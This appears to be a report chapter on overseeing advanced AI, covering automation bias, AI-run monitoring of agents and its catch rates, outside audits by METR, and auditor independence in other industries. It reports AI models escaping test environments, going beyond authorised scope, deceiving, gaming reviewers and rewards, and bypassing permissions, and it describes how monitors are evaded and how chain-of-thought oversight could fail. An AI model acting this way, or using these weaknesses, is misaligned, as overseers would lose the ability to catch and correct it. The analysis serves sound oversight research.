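Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%, which means they failed to correct wrong suggestions more than half the time.

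A human check can also make decisions worse on average. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Requiring human approval for a superintelligence's decisions would thus tend to make ordinary ones worse, and a company would have a steady commercial reason to drop the requirement. The reason to keep it is to catch the rare decision in which the AI is pursuing something its owners don't want, and average performance is almost no evidence of how well a human check would do that.

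Overseers may also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the decline. The decline is still worrying because the doctors had practised the skill for years and the comparison covered only a few months before and after the change.

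Those doctors had learned their skill before they worked with AI, but operators who join a grid company after an AI has taken over may never learn to judge a switching plan for themselves. The company could plant known errors among the AI's proposals, as airports plant images of bombs in baggage scans, to check whether operators are still paying attention. It could also have them run the network without the AI for a few shifts each month, as long as the network remained simple enough for people to run.

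## What the record of AI companies shows

The companies that build the most capable models already use AI to monitor their AI agents, because the agents produce far more work than people could read. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures on this monitoring and its failures. The figures show outsiders how a governance layer works in practice, although Anthropic chose what to publish.

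### What the monitors read and what people read

In April 2026 Anthropic published a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better at autonomous research and engineering than its earlier models. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, monitored the company's internal agents. One monitor read the agents' outputs, including their written reasoning before acting. It covered most employees' use of the most common agent software and a 5% sample of other outputs that showed signs of tool use. A second monitor also read the instructions and documents the agents had received. It checked a quarter of the agents' actions in the common software and much smaller samples of other traffic.

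The first monitor flagged 12,000 of every million outputs in ordinary internal traffic. A further stage filtered out common false alarms, summarised what was left and passed the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week. AI therefore does nearly all the sorting, and people mostly see the cases it ranks as most worrying.

All of this happens after the agent has acted. That is good enough when people can undo the harm, or when catching a small misdeed prevents a larger one later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists isolated computing environments, classifiers that block some actions by internal agents, and reviews of code changes as ways to stop actions beforehand. Isolation works like the enforcement layer in the grid example, because a missing network connection blocks the agent regardless of what it argues. A classifier, however, is a model and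 can be wrong.

People can also stop or reverse training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from August 2026, Anthropic described how it had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. In April the company froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month, and found faults in more than 10% of them. Anthropic does sometimes use its authority to stop, even when that means losing time in a competitive industry.

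### How often the monitors catch bad behaviour

Anthropic's April update gives the results of tests on cases that the company already knew to be bad.

| What the monitor reads | Test cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Models that researchers had trained to misbehave | 3 of 3 |
| Outputs only | Stealthy sabotage, judged from written reasoning | 96% |
| Outputs only | Single pieces of invented misaligned reasoning | 72% |
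| Prompts and outputs | Invented records of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Prompts and outputs | Real internal cases of reckless or insecure behaviour | 5 of 7 |
| Prompts and outputs | Attacks devised by AI models | 14 of 15 |
| Prompts and outputs | Moderate-effort attacks by an outside tester, counted by strategy | 7.5 of 10 |
| Prompts and outputs | The same tester's best strategy | about 0% |

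The last row matters most for a superintelligence, because a system that found this strategy could use it every time, as with the governors' shared blind spot. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit the known weaknesses, partly because the model didn't name them when researchers asked it to guess. That argument is reasonable for a model of limited ability, but it gets weaker as models become more capable, and a deceptive model might find a weakness and not disclose it.

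The monitor may have scored lower on real cases than on invented ones by chance. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases would catch five or fewer out of seven about 15% of the time. A larger problem is that researchers can test a monitor only on misbehaviour that somebody noticed. Nobody knows how many cases both the monitor and the staff missed, so nobody can calculate the true catch rate.

The outside tester came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new vulnerabilities.

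Audits of a model before deployment are a separate check. Anthropic has tested its audits four times on models it had deliberately made misaligned, and they succeeded three times. The fourth missed a model that put flaws into code only in particular circumstances, though the company's monitors detected this behaviour. Layers of oversight should work this way, with one catching what another misses, but a single success doesn't show how often they do.

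Anthropic also looked for collusion, because Claude models had graded and monitored Mythos Preview throughout its development. Researchers spent tens of hours reading records, a substantial minority of which they had selected without using the models' scores. They found few important problems that the models had missed and no sign of deliberate tampering. The company also staged a few scenarios in which a model monitored another copy of itself and might overlook bad behaviour. Nothing worrying happened, but most of the grading was done by another Claude model, which might also collude.

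### Failures that monitoring did not catch

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment.

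Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-assisted scan of about 141,000 records that missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August while assembling records to share with METR. The company then widened the search to 481 million records. A first scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the company found nothing else as serious. In this case, preparing for an external auditor (a body outside the developer that examines its systems or conduct) improved detection before the auditor had read anything.

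The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found another failure when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise and deliberately gave the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its own account on 4 August, so the public didn't depend on the developer to disclose the failure.

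Anthropic concluded that its work on monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. For most evaluations, it had only run automated checks on a sample of records afterward. It has since added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Some failures had simpler causes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. In another case from the August report, discussed by ai.rud.is (2026), an agent got around its permissions, and people found out only because of what it deleted. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A published catch rate applies only to the traffic that reaches the monitor,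 so before trusting a governance layer, somebody also has to check that it is switched on everywhere it should be.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer. Having a person review an AI monitor's warnings can therefore reduce the share of faults that are removed. If the monitor flags 90% of faults and the reviewer wrongly dismisses a fifth of those, only 72% are removed.

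Anthropic disclosed much of this voluntarily, which reflects well on its reporting. But voluntary disclosure makes comparisons between companies unreliable, since a company that published less would appear to have fewer problems. Even thezvi's favourable review in *Anthropic Risk Report* depends on the presumption that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

### The plan to have AI align its successors

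As models improve, companies plan to have AI do much of the research on aligning later AI, meaning making it reliably do what people want, in addition to monitoring. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* traces the plan to OpenAI's former Superalignment team, which in 2023 set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher".

The idea is for people to first build a model about as good as they are at alignment research and satisfy themselves that they can trust it. Many copies of that model would then work on aligning a somewhat more capable one, which could do the same for its own successor, so that people would not have to align a superintelligence directly. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers the first step much easier than aligning a superintelligence.

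The main argument for the plan is that it is necessary. Transformer estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025, and AI may soon speed up the research that makes models more capable. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, told Transformer that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options."

AI already writes code, runs experiments, reads other models' reasoning and helps to audit new models. Anthropic's August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from its models. People can check any error Claude points out, but Claude's agreement is only weak evidence that the assessment is right, because a misaligned model would also have reason to agree.

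Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, describes the main difficulty in using AI to help with alignment as circular. An AI capable enough to help substantially would also be capable enough to endanger people, so it would have to be fairly well aligned before it could start. When Transformer asked researchers how they decide whether a model is ready for this work, they knew of no public test and no agreed standard.

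Alignment research also has few known answers to check results against. Greenblatt says that training discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because they lose reward for it. A model that did slightly careless research could pass its habits to its successor without intending to deceive anyone, much like the leakage in EleutherAI's model of AI labour. The plan therefore seems most promising for tasks whose results people can verify, such as finding a fault in a training environment, and least convincing where the automated researcher has to decide whether its successor is honest.

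Anthropic's experience in spring 2026 shows why companies want AI help and why they should be careful with it. The company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to make a decision about each one that was flagged. It solved the immediate problem by freezing changes for a month. Such a freeze would stop much more work at a company whose AI did most of its research.

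### Ways in which oversight could get worse

Current monitoring depends on features of today's models that later ones may not have. For *Loss of Oversight*, a report that AISI published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-governmental organisations and universities. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and concluded that it probably will degrade unless developers intervene.

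The most important of these features is that models reason in readable text, which developers call the chain of thought. It lets a monitor see a plan before the agent acts on it, and it can reveal why an agent took an action that looks harmless. A monitor that sees only actions works well when the harmful ones are obvious. On the electricity grid, it could catch a command to cut off a hospital, but probably not a harmful plan spread over a year of switching operations.

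Readable reasoning could disappear in several ways. Developers might adopt designs in which a model reasons in its internal numerical state and produces no text until it has finished. If training rewards or penalises a model's written reasoning, the model might learn to write reasoning that pleases its monitors. Anthropic tries to avoid this kind of training, but it found in 2026 that misconfigured software had introduced it into a fraction of its training runs. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed better than earlier models and was better at avoiding monitoring.

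Audits have a similar weakness, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on Mythos Preview by suppressing internal activity associated with recognising a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, while others, such as deception and power-seeking, changed little. The company relies mainly on records of real use, where there is no test to recognise. Those records are better evidence about ordinary work than about the rare situations where a model would gain most from misbehaving.

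The experts disagreed about how serious these problems are. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists disputes over whether hidden reasoning will replace reasoning in text, whether monitoring actions will be enough to prevent harm, and whether staged temptations reveal how a model would really behave. Training models to be more honest about their own conduct might help, but the experts disagreed about whether that honesty would last outside training. Tools for examining a model's internal activity could become a fallback, though Taylor and colleagues judge them not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

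In the report, "likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The ratings are judgements, not measured frequencies, and they do not cover substantially superhuman systems. The report also covers only whether overseers can detect unwanted behaviour, leaving aside the harder question of how to train a system that knows far more than its judges.

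The ratings are probably too optimistic for a governed superintelligence, because greater capability would tend to make most of these problems worse. In a post about the report, Taylor (2026) described current oversight as "Not great, not terrible" and suggested that overseers may be "on easy-mode today". The institute warns in its summary that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the features that oversight depends on. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers start tracking and reporting these features.

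### An outside assessment with most of its evidence removed

From August to October 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research. The pace matters for oversight because faster progress leaves less time to study each model before the next one replaces it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for about eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

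METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Using Anthropic's version of a standard capabilities index, METR estimated that the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

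Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This is a good reason for safety, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would help everyone do it. But a company protecting its trade secrets would want the same redactions, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

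METR kept the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public can therefore see where evidence is missing, but still has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself found open to several interpretations.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's private and public statements. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have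 been more informative.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty, but the public wording obscured how close the estimate was to 2. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic on the more important point, that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It disagreed about the warning system, because it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to what it expected from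 future models, not to what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests outside scrutiny may have had some influence, but Anthropic could also have reached this view on its own.

METR's independence has varied with the terms of its work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's internal report as evidence, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept their conclusions. Even an unused veto can matter, since reviewers may soften a criticism to make sure it appears. METR has still published harsh criticisms. In May, METR (2026) found that the evidence in an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support the report's conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and poorly designed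 to show much about risk.

METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. It still needs a company's permission to enter, and the company can decline to invite it back unless a law guarantees access. An auditor that is given a company's secrets also has to be secure. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

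### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI provided the clearest public example of a company using its authority to stop. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help, which would have made it commercially valuable.

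Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One concerned staying within the scope a user had authorised, and the other reporting what the model had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). These are the two things an accountable agent most needs to get right. In the grid example, this means proposing only permitted operations and reporting them truthfully afterwards.

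Safety tests found deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, and somebody at OpenAI had the power to cancel its release. But the decision did not stop development of the technology. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, notes that OpenAI planned to use the same base model for further research. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, because staff already use them inside the company.

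The decision is also weak evidence about models that pass, because a system that is better at deceiving may recognise the test and pass it. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. To know whether the company had removed the tendency to deceive or only made it harder to detect, an outsider would need the test results for both models, details of the changes made between them, and new tests that neither model had encountered in training.

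It is also not always clear who can withdraw a model after people have started to use it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis of companies' public documents that found a named role with the power to approve a model's temporary use before an audit is complete, but none with the power to end that use. Someone inside a company may well have that power, but in an emergency staff would need to know who that person was and whether executives could overrule that person.

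### The people who raise concerns

Less than two weeks after shelving the model, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

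The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies that applied to them, and both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about what its staff share with an auditor, and employees may break them in good faith. But whatever the reason for a dismissal, if it leads the remaining staff to decide that speaking to an evaluator is risky, the evaluator will hear less, and its next report may look more reassuring as a result. The same problem arises in the economic models where a monitor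 may stay silent out of fear.

METR published the stress test of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, thirteen days after the announcement, so some outside scrutiny continued despite the dispute.

OpenAI has also reportedly broken up its Preparedness team, which it set up in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. Spreading such specialists among the teams that build models could help them learn of problems earlier, but it could also leave them reporting to managers whose products they are supposed to question. The effect depends on who now approves the assessments and who can overrule them, which can't be inferred from the reorganisation alone.

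### Who can overrule Anthropic's board

The people who can replace a company's directors are at the top of its governance layer. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) describes an unusual arrangement set out in Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, dated 26 October 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own shares in the company.

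On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing this control. It ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

Investors therefore can't replace the board to force the company to release a model. This protects decisions like the month-long freeze on training environments from shareholders who would prefer faster growth. But investors also can't remove the founders if the founders become the problem. Only the trust could then change the majority of the board, and it would need to learn of the problem in time, probably from the company, which the founders run.

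The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so its independence depends on who has to agree to an amendment. The filing shows how the votes are divided, but it can't show whether trustees with no direct shareholding would oppose the founders over a model worth many billions of dollars, or whether they would understand the evidence well enough to know that they should.

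## Field evidence on auditors, and laws on who chooses them

Auditors of factories and company accounts often depend on the businesses they examine, much as METR depends on the permission of AI companies. Economists have tested the effects of changing this dependence.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditing firm, which measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution control board. The board recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Still, auditors, plants and the board all agreed that the reports were unreliable. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and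 Regulatory Compliance in India*, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to carry out in full, which probably led many auditors to skip some tests.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system, run with the board. The trial changed four things at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

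1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the engineers would visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

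At plants under the old rules, 29% of audit reports falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. They reported nearly three quarters of the plants as just under the limit, when only 19% were.

The new rules made such false reports 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from picking better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

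Plants had good reason to respond, because the board punished serious violations when it had evidence. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten. More honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the board had never acted on them.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. If repeat measurements were the only change, plants would still hire their auditors, so an auditor would still want a reputation for leniency. Plants could also still bribe auditors if the only change were a higher fee. The repeat visits served the same purpose as Rahman's covert tests, without anyone having to plant a fault.

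Nobody in the experiment systematically checked the engineers. Their colleges weren't allowed to audit plants of this class, so a plant couldn't offer them future contracts. The chain of checkers therefore ended with people who had little to gain from lying, though a plant could still have offered them a bribe.

### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with government money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

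To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much material the roads contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, then subtracted that from what the village claimed to have spent. The missing money averaged 24% across all the villages. The promise of an audit reduced it by eight percentage points, from roughly 28% to 20%.

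Even officials who knew that auditors were coming failed to account for almost a fifth of the money. The auditors mostly found procedural problems and rarely found proof of a crime. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some replaced one form of corruption with another.

Olken also tested monitoring by the community. In some villages, hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending raised attendance by about 40%. Other villages received both invitations and anonymous comment forms. Neither method reduced missing money by a statistically significant amount on average. The invitations did reduce missing wages, but not missing materials, which made up about three quarters of spending. Olken argues that villagers had their own pay to protect, but each could leave checking materials such as gravel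 to someone else.

The comment forms reduced missing spending only where schools handed them out. When the village government took part, officials could steer the forms towards their supporters. An AI company that ran the only channel for complaints about its own system would have the same opportunity.

In Indonesia, a guaranteed audit reduced the missing money by less than a third, while the Gujarat reform, with only a one-in-five chance of a repeat measurement, removed four fifths of the false reports. The two studies measured different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the checks also differed in what they could detect, and auditing every case doesn't help much if the audit can't detect what matters. The engineers in Gujarat repeated the exact measurement that the auditor might have faked. The auditors in Indonesia seldom found proof of theft, and engineers had to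 dig up the road to show how much was missing.

### A regulator that inspects auditors

American companies still hire and pay their own auditors, but since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected the audit firms. It examines a sample of each firm's audits, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for the others, and by law must publish a report on each inspection.

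The most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts in a deficient audit may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. It found 3 of 64 Deloitte audits deficient. The PCAOB chooses which audits to inspect largely by risk, so the rates don't describe all audits. The latest figures, in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026), come from parts of 780 audits by 143 firms.

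| Audit firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The US "Big Four" | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, over 100 clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, 100 clients or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Foreign firms outside them | 76% | 58% |

These figures could mean that auditors have improved or that their inspector, the PCAOB, has become more lenient. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects leniency. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5% in two years. If the Big Four had followed their earlier trend, their combined rate would have been 14% to 17%, not 8%.

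Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The new chair and the chair's chief of staff both used to work for Ernst & Young. Audit firms see a draft of each report and can contest it in private, and one large law firm told its clients in July that there had never been a better time to contest one. Kramer admits that this explanation is speculative.

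Some evidence points the other way. Bill Flook of Checkpoint News reported that the PCAOB still faulted about a third of the audits it inspected at BDO and Grant Thornton, the two other firms with annual reports. The share of audits faulted also fell steeply at small American firms, which have little political influence. That could reflect a general decline in strictness or a general improvement in audits. Enforcement did weaken. Cornerstone Research counted 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year.

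Outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential. Kramer points out that companies' audit committees could ask their auditors what changed between the draft and the final report, and that Congress could demand the records. The PCAOB adds a useful second level of checking, and its findings help investors compare firms. But its published figures are only as trustworthy as the board, which depends on politicians who can replace its members.

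### Private verifiers for AI

Several proposals would create a similar profession for AI. A government would set safety outcomes and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether developers achieve them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, who calls a version of it "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

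The argument for private verifiers is that legislators and government agencies understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and any detailed rules the government writes will soon be out of date. Specialist organisations could keep their tests current, and competition would give them a reason to improve. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that one body would build the system, another would test it and a third would set the standard.

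Hadfield's version would make developers pay for this oversight, while Fathom's lets them opt in. At a panel in February 2026, Fathom's Shana Mansbach said developers would opt in because certification would clarify what courts expect of a careful company, make products easier to insure and impress customers (Digital Watch, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, 2026). Hiroki Hibuka, a former Japanese policymaker on the same panel, doubted that executives would seek verification without a clear economic benefit, and suggested that governments could require it when they buy AI. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI who founded an institute that promotes AI audits, also expects pressure from business customers, insurers and investors (Fortune, January 2026).

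A voluntary scheme attracts the companies that expect to pass. This is a serious weakness for the most dangerous systems, because a developer with doubts about its model could decline the test.

The Institute for Law & AI objects that, under the leading proposals, the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier, so a verifier that gave failing results could lose clients to a more lenient one. A similar system produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. Like the proposed verifiers, the auditors there were certified, competed with one another and risked losing their certificates. Competition lowered their fees but didn't make their reports more accurate, because the plants that chose them cared more about passing than about accuracy.

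The Gujarat reform suggests a way to keep private verifiers without this conflict. Developers could pay into a common fund, a public body could assign verifiers at random, and a second team could repeat some of their tests. Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified organisations. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, but Mansbach told the panel that technical expertise in AI is scarce outside the leading companies. If only two or three organisations could do the work, each would soon know the others' methods, and a developer could guess fairly well which one it would be assigned.

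### Putting an insurer's money at risk

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. A developer would still choose its insurer and might look for the cheapest one. But an insurer that underestimated the danger to win a customer would have to pay for the damage, while a lenient verifier might lose only some of its reputation. Insurers would therefore have reason to inspect the AI before covering it and to charge careless developers more.

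This works best for harms that are fairly frequent and limited in size. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, and it has little reason to charge for the other 99% of the expected damage. Larger insurance pools would narrow this gap, but no pool could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed much of the economy, and if people had lost control of the system, there might be nobody able to collect.

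Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, which don't exist for superintelligence. Mansbach said that insurers were refusing to cover some products that use AI. If insurance were compulsory, such a refusal would amount to a ban. A ban might be right for a system whose risks nobody can estimate, but insurance companies would then be making a decision that many people would expect a government to make.

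Insurance therefore seems to complement inspection well for ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's records. It protects much less well against the failures that make a governed superintelligence worrying.

### How the laws and bills deal with the checker

As of December 2026, American and European laws and bills differ on who should check the auditors. The table compares three of these laws and bills with the older systems.

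| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The pollution board, mostly on paper |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineers who repeat the readings |
| US company accounts | The company's audit committee | The company | The PCAOB, under the SEC |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | The developer, from a licensed group | The developer | Federal overseers |
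| Connecticut's pilot | The developer, from up to five approved bodies | The developer | The state's consumer-protection department |
| EU AI Act, where it requires an outside assessor | Usually the developer | The developer | A national authority, then the European Commission |

The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by pointing out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its aircraft may fly. An important difference is that aviation regulators have detailed standards to apply, while the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, according to an overview of the bills that Transformer published in early December.

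Without such standards, a verifier may check whether a company follows a policy the company wrote. One of the verification model's developers, from Fathom, had promised more in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The article supported an earlier draft of the bill and compared verification to a crash test of the product itself.

Connecticut has already enacted a pilot lasting several years, under which certification would help a company defend itself in court but not fully protect it from liability. A Californian bill, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from such claims, but it failed this session. Connecticut's weaker reward is safer because a court can still examine a certified product after something goes wrong, and so test the verifier's judgement. With at most five verifiers, the state could also feasibly repeat some of their work. The Gujarat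 evidence suggests that whether it does so matters more than whether the verifiers are licensed.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would stop AI developers from choosing who checks them. According to Transformer, the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which would give insurers a defined liability to cover. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

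Government evaluators wouldn't need to win clients, but they would depend on whoever ran their agency. If Kramer is right about the PCAOB, a change of government can weaken such a body without any change in the law. Evaluators who work in a company's offices for years may also come to share its outlook or hope for a job there.

Europe has the longest chain of oversight. Under the EU AI Act, an authority in each country approves and monitors the outside assessors, called notified bodies. That authority must have no conflicts of interest with them, and the European Commission can investigate an assessor whose competence is in doubt. Yet the Act requires an outside assessor for only some high-risk systems. AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity counts as high-risk, but its developer carries out the assessment itself. The central system in the grid example could therefore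 reach the market without an outside assessment, although national authorities could investigate it later.

These duties also do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover. General-purpose models come under separate rules, which a voluntary code of practice explains in detail.

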